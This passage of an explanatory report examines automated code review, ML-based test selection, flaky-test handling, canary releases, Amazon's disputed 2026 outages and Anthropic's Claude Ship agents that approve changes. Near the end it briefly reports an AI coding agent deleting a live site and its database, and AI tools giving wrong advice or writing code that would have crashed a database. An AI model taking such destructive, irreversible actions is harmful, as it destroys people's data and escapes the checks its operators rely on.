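Either figure would be a large improvement, but selection affects it too, because simple, low-risk changes probably close faster than others even when people review them. The median time changes spent waiting for review or in review fell by only 35%, which suggests that much of the difference came from outside review. For example, RADAR's changes may have needed fewer revisions or merged without waiting for their authors to return.

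Adams and colleagues estimated these time savings using what they call a difference-in-differences style of comparison. This method compares how much two groups change over the same period, on the assumption that they would otherwise have followed similar trends. The researchers acknowledge this assumption but do not publish the full model, so outsiders cannot check whether it holds.

### Whether a person would have caught the incidents

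A footnote in the paper offers more direct evidence that RADAR is safe. Experts examined every incident from RADAR's changes and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, though the note is awkwardly worded. If so, removing the human reviewers caused no incidents.

The paper does not give the number of incidents. If the usual rate was the 2023 rate of about one incident per 600 changes, one fiftieth of it would be about 18 incidents among the changes that RADAR reviewed. It would be striking if human reviewers had missed all 18, since they catch a fair share of bugs elsewhere. They might have done so because simple changes that pass every filter fail only in unusual ways, such as an unexpected interaction with another system, which a reviewer could miss even after reading the code carefully.

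The judgement is still hard to rely on. The experts knew that each change had caused an incident and had to imagine what a reviewer would have noticed without that knowledge. The paper does not report how many experts took part, whether they worked independently, or what they counted as detectable. Mixing in incidents from changes that people had reviewed, without telling the experts which were which, would have been a useful check. Even if all 18 judgements were correct, the sample is so small that reviewers could still catch up to about 15% of such incidents in the long run. The note also leaves out defects that never became incidents.

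Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They state that their safety comparison is not a causal estimate, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout. They also note that developers can fix a regression without recording an incident, that some reverts are precautionary, and that incidents can be hard to trace when several changes merged close together. Their conclusion is stronger than these caveats justify, particularly the claim that the relaxed threshold did not degrade safety.

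A randomised comparison could separate the effect of review from that of selection, and Meta has already run trials on its review process. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of the riskiest changes to normal review or to a process that added a recommended reviewer and a warning before merging. The added process led to 6% more comments and raised the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.6%, while processing time rose by less than 0.5%. The trial did not report incidents, so changes may have scored lower without being safer. The same could happen with RADAR, since developers have a reason to write changes that get low scores if this lets them skip review.

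### The case for RADAR

RADAR can be worthwhile without making changes safer. If it can pick out changes that would rarely cause harm anyway, Meta can stop using reviewers' time on them. On this view, the selection effect is evidence that the system works, because selection is its main purpose. The important measures are how many additional defects escape when people no longer review those changes, and how much reviewing it would take to catch them.

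The incident figures strongly support merging these changes without human review. If human reviewers had needed ten minutes for each of the 331,720 merged changes, they would have spent about 55,000 hours. If RADAR's changes caused 18 incidents and reviewers would have prevented half of them, preventing each incident would have taken about 6,000 hours of review. Meta could almost certainly prevent more incidents by spending that time on riskier changes. Preventing a single outage might justify that much review, but only if the outage were very severe.

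Ordinary defects weaken the argument somewhat. Suppose Meta reverts 1.5% of other changes and therefore 0.5% of RADAR's, or about 2,700. If human review would have prevented half of those reverts, it would have taken about 40 hours of reviewing to prevent each one. That still looks like too much time for most defects, but it is much easier to justify than the figure for incidents, and it leaves out defects that developers fixed without a revert or never noticed. The revert rate and the ten-minute review time are assumptions, so Meta would need its own counts to draw a firm conclusion.

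The human review that RADAR replaces may also be less thorough than a careful ten-minute review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved many more changes without comment as volume grew. RADAR at least has written criteria, a record of each decision and a way to suspend recipes that cause trouble. A tired reviewer approving the fiftieth simple change of the day may add little to these safeguards.

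Human review also spreads knowledge of the code, and that benefit is lost for the changes RADAR merges. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is favourable for now because these changes differ from those that people usually review. They cite a network analysis as support but do not report its results, and they accept that the balance may shift as RADAR merges more changes.

Other companies may find the system hard to copy. Meta has extensive automated tests, releases changes in stages and keeps almost all its code in one repository. It also has far more incidents to learn from than most companies. Abreu and colleagues trained their risk score on about 855,000 changes, including 1,981 that had caused incidents. At a similar rate, a company that merges 10,000 changes a year would have only about 23 incident-causing changes to add to its training data annually. Such a company could adopt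 the exclusions and the AI reviewer, but it would probably have to replace the risk score with simple rules or a model trained elsewhere.

RADAR excludes open-source code, but InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now has an open-source system modelled on RADAR, called GreenLight. It lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers. Maintainers know the code well, so their changes may cause fewer problems than those of outside contributors, regardless of who reviews them. A comparison between the two groups would therefore have its own selection effect.

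## Letting a learned model choose which tests to run

When no person reads a change, automated tests are among the few checks that can stop a defect before the merge. In 2018, developers at Facebook (now Meta) submitted tens of thousands of changes a week to the company's mobile code. Each change could affect around 10,000 tests, too many to run every time. Almost 99.9% of those tests passed, so running them rarely gave developers anything to act on. Facebook therefore trained a model to predict which tests would fail, and ran mainly those. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, and later work at other companies borrows heavily from it.

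### How Facebook's model chose tests in 2018

Facebook had previously chosen tests using its build system, which records which code depends on which. Facebook ran every test that depended on a changed file, even indirectly. According to *Predictive test selection*, a post on the company's engineering blog, this meant running as many as a quarter of all available tests on an average change.

The model estimates the chance that each test on that list will fail. Some of its inputs describe the change, such as the types of file it touches and how often developers have modified those files in the past 3, 14 and 56 days. Others describe the test, including its project and how often it has failed in the past 7 to 56 days. Another input is the number of dependency steps between the changed files and the test. None of these inputs describes what the edit does, so correcting a spelling mistake in a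 comment would give every test the same score as removing a security check from the same file.

Facebook trained the model on three months of past test results. Each example paired a change with a test, and Facebook labelled it a failure only if the test failed on every one of up to ten attempts. The model learned which combinations of inputs tended to precede failures.

For each change, Facebook ran every test that scored above a threshold. It also ran up to about 230 of the highest-scoring tests, whatever their scores, so that a change with no tests above the threshold still got some testing.

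Together, the two rules selected less than a third of the tests the old method would have run, and halved machine costs. They still caught more than 95% of failing tests, and at least one failing test for more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The rate for changes is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and a single failure is enough to block it. The two highest-scoring tests alone caught 70% of faulty changes. At a company where most faulty changes break only one test, the rate for changes would be much closer to the rate for tests.

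Facebook counted a change as faulty only if an existing test would fail on it, so the 99.9% is a share of the regressions that the full set of tests would have caught. It excludes defects that no test covers.

### Test selection at other companies

Facebook's figures predate coding agents. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Google uses after changes merge. Google already selects tests with machine learning before the merge, then runs all affected tests in large batches afterwards. The newer model picks a smaller set to run about every 20 minutes between those batches. On three months of production data, running a quarter of the tests caught 85% of new breakages, and the median time to detect a newly broken test fell from 107 minutes to 37.

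T-Technologies, the company behind the Russian bank T-Bank, selects user-interface tests for a mobile app. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results below, which are monthly averages from daily use.

| Share of tests run | Failing tests caught | Time for the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 26% | 7 minutes |
| 15% | 95% | 36 minutes |
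| 100% | 100% | 202 minutes |

The company normally runs 50 tests per change, or 0.8% of the total, and developers can merge if none of them fails. About three quarters of the failing tests don't run until after the merge, although the same setting had appeared to catch 60% of failing tests on past data. One possible reason for the gap is that the model learned from nightly test runs, each covering a whole day's changes, but had to make predictions for single changes. Running 15% of the tests caught 97% of failing tests on past data and 95% in practice.

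InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) reports that Meta now also generates new tests for each change during code review, and that this detects about four times as many bugs. If few bugs were detected before, a fourfold rise could still leave most of them undetected. But generated tests can cover behaviour that no existing test checks, which even a perfect selection model cannot do.

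### How many regressions a high catch rate leaves

A small miss rate can still let regressions through regularly at a company that merges thousands of changes a day. In older slides, Google estimated that 96% of changes did not switch any test between passing and failing. The table below therefore assumes that 4% of changes break a test. This is slightly too high for Google, since some of those changes would have fixed failing tests instead.

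| Faulty changes caught | Missed per day at 1,000 changes | Missed per day at 10,000 changes | Missed per day at 50,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 4 | 20 |
| 95% | 2 | 20 | 100 |

At 10,000 changes a day, Facebook's rate would let through about two regressions in a five-day week, while a slightly lower rate of 99% would let through 20.

At Google, Kondareddy and colleagues counted about 20,000 distinct breakages over three months of testing after the merge, or around 220 a day. Skipped tests caused only some of these. Two changes can also each pass their tests alone but break something when developers merge both. At Facebook, such conflicts caused significantly more of the breakages found after the merge than the selection model did.

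### Tests that never run leave no labels

A model trained on the results of the tests it selects may never learn to select the ones it wrongly skips. Suppose changes to a payments library sometimes break a report in another part of the company, but the model gives the report's test a low score. The test doesn't run, so the system records no failure. When engineers retrain the model, the new data contains no sign of the connection, and the score stays low. If they count skipped tests as passes, retraining will push the score even lower.

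To fix this, Facebook ran all dependent tests on a random sample of changes, including the tests the model would have skipped. It used machines that were idle outside busy hours and could cover almost a quarter of changes. The results supplied the missing labels and let engineers measure how many failures the model missed. Without such a sample, a catch rate based only on the selected tests would always be 100%.

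T-Technologies gets complete labels by training on nightly runs of all its tests. However, its largest repositories can receive 100 commits in a day, and a failure that night doesn't show which commit caused it. The model may learn to associate the failed test with unrelated files that changed on the same day.

Even complete records contain few examples of rare failures. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) studied BMW's autonomous driving software, the code-quality platform Teamscale, and GitLab. Across the three projects, 39% of failing tests had no earlier recorded failure. A model that relies heavily on past failures tends to rank such tests too low.

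The researchers also trained a model on which tests developers had edited in the same commit as the code. A developer who changes a calculation often updates its test too, so the version history links the two even if the test has never failed. They scored each model on how early it ranked the failing tests. A random order scores about 0.5, and a score near 1 means the failing tests come first. The model trained on edits scored 0.91 at BMW, 0.88 at Teamscale and 0.86 at GitLab, compared with 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 for a model trained on filtered failure records.

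The new model did best where there were few failure records, but it did significantly worse than the failure-trained model when BMW's acceptance tests were included. These tests check safety and other requirements that software must meet before it goes into a car. Developers write most of them once and rarely edit them, so the version history links them to little of the code. A company using such a model would do better to run its safety tests by a fixed rule, whatever scores the model gives them.

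### Flaky tests corrupt the labels

A *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or on an outside service. If engineers treat flaky failures as real ones, the model learns to predict which tests are unreliable instead of which tests a change has broken. At Facebook, flaky failures outnumbered consistent ones by about four to one. Jungwirth and colleagues cite a Google estimate that up to 84% of switches from pass to fail came from flaky tests.

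Machalica and colleagues trained a second model without separating flaky failures from consistent ones. When it selected 15% of tests, it caught about 90% of all failures but only about 70% of the consistent ones. Engineers who evaluated it on the same unfiltered data would have expected it to miss about 10% of real failures, when it actually missed about 30%. Bad labels therefore make the model worse and also make the decline harder to detect.

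Jungwirth and colleagues tested the same weakness by randomly flipping a share of the training labels. Flipping 10% made the failure-trained model significantly worse on all three projects. Real flaky failures are less evenly spread, so the experiment shows their effect only roughly. Flaky results don't affect the model trained on edits, because it never uses test outcomes as labels, but unrelated edits in the same commit can still distort its training.

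Repeating failed tests filters out most flaky results, but it can also filter out real defects. Facebook's rule treats a test's failures as flaky if the test passes even once on the changed code. But some regressions are intermittent, such as a fault that appears only when two operations finish in the wrong order. If a regression made a test fail nine times out of ten, the test would fail all ten attempts only about 35% of the time. Otherwise, the rule would dismiss the failures as flaky, and the model would learn nothing from them.

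### Models that dismiss failures as flaky

Some companies also use automation to decide whether a test failure should count. According to Kondareddy and colleagues, Google's pre-merge testing includes "advisors" that can ignore failures or rerun the tests. This spares developers from investigating false alarms, but wrongly ignoring a failure discards a warning the test has already produced.

Published error rates are worrying, though they come from research detectors and not from Google's advisors. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and found that existing methods for detecting flaky tests classified 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. A build with a real fault had on average one test that revealed it and about 250 flaky ones. At that ratio, a rule that dismissed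 every failure as flaky would be right 99.6% of the time but miss every regression, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

A flaky test can still detect a real fault. In Chromium, some tests that revealed faults in one build were flaky in others. A detector that correctly labels a test as flaky may therefore be wrong about a particular failure of that test. T-Technologies removes tests with unstable records before each selected run. If a removed test is the only one covering some code, no test checks that code before the merge.

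It is also unclear how well models can identify flaky tests. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) found that five simple classifiers could separate flaky from stable tests using only the words in the test code, because many flaky tests use the same commands for running tasks in parallel. But *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) notes that earlier classifiers that did well on benchmarks generalised poorly under more realistic conditions, because they had learned the vocabulary of their training data. In its experiments, large language models also performed poorly at the task.

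*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) compared a trained classifier with a rule that labels every test flaky. The rule scored higher in 19 of 23 projects on a measure that combines precision and recall for flaky tests. That measure does not count correctly identified stable tests, which favours the rule, but a useful classifier should still have beaten it easily. On this evidence, a test's code is a poor basis for dismissing its failures.

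Even a much better classifier could undo the benefit of careful test selection. Suppose 400 faulty changes a day each break one test, and the selection model runs the right test 99.9% of the time. If the classifier then wrongly dismisses 5% of real failures, about 20 regressions get through each day instead of 0.4. Changes that break several tests are less likely to get through, because the classifier would have to dismiss every failure.

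### Code changes after training

Developers add files, rewrite modules and retire tests, so the connections a model has learned go out of date. Plyusnin and colleagues found that they could usually wait up to six months to retrain without much loss, but performance could suffer when developers were building new modules, because the model had no data on the new files. They now retrain every two weeks.

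Facebook retrained its model every week and automatically replaced the old one if the new one met set targets on the latest week's results. That check could still miss a problem confined to one part of the codebase. If a new module accounts for 2% of failing tests and the model skips half of them, the company's overall catch rate falls only from 95% to about 94%, which would look normal.

Frequent retraining also takes time to have an effect. If a model is trained on three months of data, then a week after a sudden shift only about one-thirteenth of that data comes from after the shift. Introducing a coding agent that writes larger changes, or touches unfamiliar combinations of files, could cause such a shift.

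### How long a missed regression waits for a full run

The usual safeguard is to run all the tests periodically on the merged code. Facebook did this every few hours and built releases only from versions that passed. A regression the selection model missed could still disrupt other developers' work, but would not reach users if a reliable test covered it.

The delay depends mainly on how often all the tests are run. If developers merge changes evenly through the day, a nightly run starts an average of 12 hours after each merge. At T-Technologies, where all the tests take nearly three and a half hours, a missed regression could go unnoticed for more than 15 hours on average. In a repository with 100 commits a day, about 50 more commits would arrive before the run started. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest selecting tests during the week and running them all at the weekend, which would leave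 some regressions in place for days.

When a full run finds a failure, someone still has to work out which of the many changes it covers caused it. At Google, a broken test typically starts failing one to two hours after the merge, but the author may not hear about it, or see the change reverted, for four hours or more. Google searches for the responsible change automatically, and a check of more than 250 of the search's conclusions found about 98% correct. But Google automatically reverts only changes that break at least ten test or build targets, so a regression that breaks one specialised test has to wait for a person to deal with it.

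The wait can also grow as developers submit more changes. Google starts a new full run only when the previous one has freed enough machines, and Kondareddy and colleagues report that teams are waiting longer for results because demand is rising. If a company releases new versions more often than it completes full runs, some regressions will reach users before the relevant test has run, leaving later checks such as canary releases to catch them.

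Many smaller companies can avoid these risks by not skipping tests. AWS's *Balance developer feedback and test coverage using advanced test selection* advises that, before turning to machine learning, teams run tests in parallel, remove stale ones and run the most informative ones first. A learned model can also help order the tests. If the team still runs all of them before merging, a bad prediction delays the discovery of a regression by minutes, and every test still produces a label for training the model.

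## Amazon's 2026 outages and the checks made during deployment

When tests miss a regression, only the checks made during deployment can stop it from reaching every user. The March 2026 outages at Amazon's online store became a widely cited example of what happens when changes get past those checks, and they started a public argument over whether AI was to blame.

The longest outage, on 5 March, lasted six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents at the store in one week.

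### What the internal note said and how Amazon replied

On 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other systems or users. The note linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes. Its list of contributing factors, quoted in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, included generative AI use "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". According to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), CNBC then reported that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. This may have been because the author found that the claim was wrong, or because Amazon did not want it to circulate.

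In its public reply, Amazon said that the meeting covered a few unrelated outages from one week, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

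| | Reports of internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Period | A trend since the third quarter of 2025 | Outages within one week |
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes were one of several factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval of AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval | No new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools |

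The first two rows can both be true. A trend over several months can include AI-related incidents outside the week Amazon described, and a change can be AI-assisted even if a person typed every line. Both sides agree that an AI tool gave bad advice before at least one incident. That incident has not been shown to be the six-hour outage, although some headlines treated them as the same event. No public evidence supports the claim that AI-written code took down the store.

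Amazon had made a similar argument about a fault that disrupted AWS Cost Explorer in one region in December 2025. Customers of Amazon's cloud business use the tool to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make the changes involved. A senior employee told the newspaper that this was one of two outages that were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

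### What changed in the approval rules

After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The changes after March are less clear. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied introducing such a rule.

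Business Insider later reported a broader measure, citing internal documents. According to NDTV's summary, a 90-day "code safety reset" covered 335 of the store's most critical systems, and their engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary way to add "controlled friction" while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards. If the rule applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI.

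A rule based on the system is also easier to enforce than one based on AI use, because an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then types the command leaves no AI-written code to label. But a second reviewer may consult the same outdated wiki. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), one Amazon engineer also said that people were relying on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing code altogether.

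### How a canary release limits the damage

Amazon complained that an error spread too far, which canary releases are meant to prevent. Amazon has not said whether the March deployment used one. The process below is typical, though details vary by company.

The release system first installs the new version on a small group of machines, the canary group, and starts a control group of the same size running the old version. Comparing the canary group with the existing machines would be less fair, because a newly started program is often slower until it has loaded the data it uses most. The system then sends each group a random 1% of traffic. It usually assigns traffic by user, so that nobody switches versions halfway through an order.

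Next, the system compares the groups on technical measures such as failed requests, response times and memory use, and often on business measures such as completed orders. The business measures matter because a page can load quickly and without errors even when its "buy" button does nothing.

A statistical test then estimates whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. For failed requests, a common choice is

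z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₀ are the failure rates in the canary and control groups, p is their average, and n is the number of requests in each group. A z above about 2 is unusual if the versions are equally reliable. Suppose the site receives 10 million requests an hour, the old version fails on 0.10% of them and the new one on 0.15%.

| Time since the start | Requests per group | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
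|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10,000 | 10 | 15 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 100 | 150 | 3.2 | 0.2% |

The new version is 50% worse throughout, but six minutes of data is too little to rule out luck with this test. A small company might need days to collect as many requests as this site's canary receives in an hour. Response times need a different test, since a few very slow requests can distort an average. The Mann-Whitney test avoids this by ranking the readings from both groups together and checking whether one group's tend to rank higher.

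Testing many measures creates false alarms. If the system checks 20 independent measures and stops the release when any one shows a change that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it will stop 64% of sound releases. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each measure cuts this to about 5%. The system would still catch the fault in the example after an hour, but it might miss a milder one.

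If the canary passes, the system gives the new version more traffic in steps, perhaps 5%, then 25%, then all of it, and repeats the comparison each time. If the canary fails, the system automatically sends its traffic back to the old version. This is called a rollback. Unlike a revert, it leaves the faulty change in the codebase until someone removes it. A fault that blocks every order in the canary group for ten minutes blocks as many orders as a complete outage lasting six seconds.

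### Where learned detectors replace fixed thresholds

Once everyone has the new version, there is no control group left, so the monitoring system needs another baseline. The simplest is a fixed threshold. Suppose a shop normally takes 1,000 orders a minute at noon and 100 at three in the morning. An alarm set to go off below 80 orders a minute would miss a fault that blocks 90% of the noon orders. A learned detector can forecast orders from the time of day, the day of the week and recent sales, and raise an alarm when the actual number is far below the forecast. It can also combine many weak signals that would not justify an alarm individually.

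A detector based on forecasts can flag a sudden sale as a fault. A slow decline can also enter the training data and shift the forecast, so a detector that retrains every night on the last month's results could miss a gradually growing error rate that a fixed threshold would have caught. Companies therefore have good reason to keep some fixed limits alongside the model.

There is little published evidence on misses and false alarms. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), one of the few large production reports, describes a system that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It reports 92.4% precision and 100% recall for one class of releases, and 94.9% and 99.8% for another. About one in 13 alarms for the first class was therefore false, a rate most teams would accept. The perfect recall is less informative, because it is based on the fact that no bad release caused a high-impact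 outage in Azure's computing service. A release that slowly corrupted a few records would not be counted as a miss.

A high score on an academic benchmark gives a team little idea of how many bad releases an anomaly detector would miss in the team's own service. Wu and Keogh (2021), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, showed that a single line of code could solve many of the standard test problems and that some of the labels were wrong.

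### Defects that a canary cannot show

Some faults depend on inputs too rare to turn up during the canary. If a fault affects one request in a million, an hour with 100,000 canary requests has only about a 10% chance of including it, and one extra failure would go unnoticed among the 100 ordinary ones. After the full release, the same fault would cause ten failures an hour. A longer canary helps, but any canary of reasonable length could miss a fault that affects only orders placed on 29 February.

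Deployment checks miss slow data corruption because every request appears to succeed. Suppose a new version tidies up delivery addresses and drops the flat number from some of them. The site responds normally and orders complete, but days later customers start complaining about missing parcels. A rollback, like a revert, leaves the bad addresses in the database. One way to catch this earlier is to run the old and new versions on copies of the same requests and compare the records they would write.

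Other actions can't be undone at all, such as sending an email to a million customers. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website from a new laptop that was set up incorrectly. The agent mistook the live site for duplicates it was supposed to clean up and deleted it, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. A canary would not have helped, because there was only one database and the first deletion removed it. Backups, narrower permissions or a person's approval before the deletion could have limited the harm.

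A canary can also damage systems it shares with the control group. If it crashes a database that both groups use, they fail together and the comparison may show no difference. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written plausible code that would have crashed the company's production database. A failure can also spread well beyond the service where it started. AWS's large outage of October 2025, which was separate from the incidents linked to AI, began with a fault in the system that gives out network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. The fault then spread to AWS's virtual servers and load balancers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

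A canary protects only against changes that pass through it. Companies often roll out new code in stages but apply settings, permissions and manual commands everywhere at once. The misconfigured role in December was a change of this kind, and the bad advice from the wiki may have led to another.

### Why it is hard to say which change caused an incident

If a company deploys 2,400 changes a day, or about 100 an hour, and more than half are AI-assisted, almost every outage will begin within an hour of an AI-assisted change, whether or not AI contributed to it. Engineers can rule out changes that couldn't affect the failing service, but this is risky because faults can spread between services, as one did in October 2025.

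Engineers could also search for the fault by undoing half of the 100 changes, checking whether the service recovers, and repeatedly halving the remaining candidates. This would take about seven rounds, so at ten minutes a round customers would wait more than an hour. Engineers sensibly undo everything at once instead, which removes the evidence about which change was at fault. There may also be no single faulty change, because two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, and 100 changes form 4,950 pairs.

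Canary releases limit damage and also help identify which change caused a fault. If each change goes to its own randomly chosen group of users, a fault that appears in only one group can be traced to that group's change. This method fails for faults in shared systems and for changes that skip the canary. When releases overlap, Gandalf compares the time and location of faults with those of each release, then ranks the releases by how likely they are to be the cause.

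Even when the change that triggered an outage is known, it can be unclear what counts as a cause. In Amazon's wiki incident, the outdated page, the AI tool's inference, the engineer's decision and the missing limit on the damage may all have been necessary, so fixing any one of them could have prevented the outage or made it smaller. Amazon is right that a person could have given the same bad advice, but that doesn't show whether AI tools make such mistakes more frequent. The Decoder reports that the company had seen no evidence that they do, but a few incidents could not provide much evidence either way. If one of the four high-severity incidents involved AI, the long-run share of such incidents involving AI could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

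In a memo to the company's developers, Amazon's engineering leaders recommend judging AI use by long-term outcomes, but accept that these can be delayed, difficult to measure and "hard to isolate from other trends" (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the disputed cause of the outages as fact. It also lists AWS among the affected services, although Amazon denies that AWS was affected. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher counting entries in the database would count this one as a confirmed case.

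### A survey in which 81% reported an AI-linked incident

Surveys do not rely on a single company's account, but they have the same problem of attribution. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey sponsored by Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if buyers worry about bugs. The survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

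"Linked to" is weaker than the "causes" in the article's headline, and could cover anything from AI-written code that crashed a server to an engineer who had asked a chatbot for advice. The respondents were managers reporting what they remembered or had heard. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's cause, so some of the links may be mistaken.

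Even if every link to AI is correct, the 81% figure is compatible with AI playing a part in a small minority of incidents, because it is the share of companies with at least one AI-linked incident, and large companies have many incidents. If each company had 20 incidents in six months and 8% of all incidents were linked to AI, about 81% of companies would have had at least one AI-linked incident.

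A more useful survey would ask each company how many incidents it had, how many it had traced to AI-assisted changes, and what share of all its changes were AI-assisted. Suppose a company traced 12 of its 20 incidents to AI-assisted changes. If AI-assisted changes made up 60% of all changes, they caused incidents at the same rate as the others. If they made up 30%, their rate was 3.5 times as high.

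## Anthropic's agents that review, repair and approve changes

After its outages, Amazon reportedly added human review for its most critical systems. Anthropic has instead removed human review for some of its own changes, and Claude Ship lets customers do the same. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written from within that team, gives the most detailed account of how this works in practice. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and the team's checks go well beyond those Claude Ship provides.

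### How Claude Ship gets a change merged

Claude Ship's three agents are Code Review, PR Steward (which makes the repairs) and Claude Approvals. According to Help Net Security, a developer can start the process with a single command. Claude then submits the change, reviews it, and fixes problems from the review and the build. After each fix, PR Steward posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. Developers can redirect or stop PR Steward by commenting.

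Claude Approvals follows a written policy, which can depend on what Code Review found or on the team's own descriptions of kinds of change, such as edits that affect only help pages. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that GitHub, not Claude Approvals, merges an approved change, through automatic merging or a merge queue, once the change meets the repository's other rules.

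A team that wants a person involved has to set its approval rules carefully. GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a repository requires, so requiring one approval doesn't guarantee a human one. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files. Teams can also choose whether a change's author counts as a human approver. If the author counts, a change can get its one human approval without a second person looking at it, and the author may not have read much of it either. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July 2026 an agent that takes requests in Slack was merging 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes.

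A policy that approves any change without important findings also has to distinguish a clean review from a failed one. Anthropic's documentation now says that Code Review retries some interrupted reviews, but a team should still check that a failed review can't satisfy the policy.

The approval policy is also written in prose, like the agent instruction files that review agents checked poorly. One ambiguous sentence in it could affect every later decision.

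Anthropic's example of Claude Ship at work is a very safe change. Some documentation wrongly implied that a certain type of key could retrieve usage data for two subscription plans, and an agent wrote a correction. Code Review found nothing to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the correction went in that evening. Correctly approving such an easy change is little evidence of how the system handles hard ones. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

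### Which changes need no person and which need two

On the Claude Code team, much of the checking happens before anyone submits the change. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent that hasn't seen Claude's conversation reads the edit. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only those that enough voters accept. Separate checks look for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason.

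A model then assigns the change to a risk tier, which sets how many people must approve it. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, describes the tiers as follows.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
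| High | The riskiest code, and a few kinds of change that always need two people | Two |

A *feature flag* is a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. A second model can send a change to a human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one, and changes to some files always need one. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, reports that those files include billing code and CI configuration, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

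The process is therefore far from fully autonomous, but Wang says the team aims to merge most changes with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author". Changes that meet this goal may be merged without independent human review.

The tiers also depend on the model judging risk correctly. Documentation is the safest category and needs no human approval, but it can still cause trouble. The advice behind one of Amazon's incidents came from an outdated internal wiki, and a wrong page can do more damage now that agents increasingly act on what they read.

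The team has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approval when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, changes keep merging under the existing rules until someone notices the rise on a dashboard and decides to tighten them.

### Why the number of reverts probably rose

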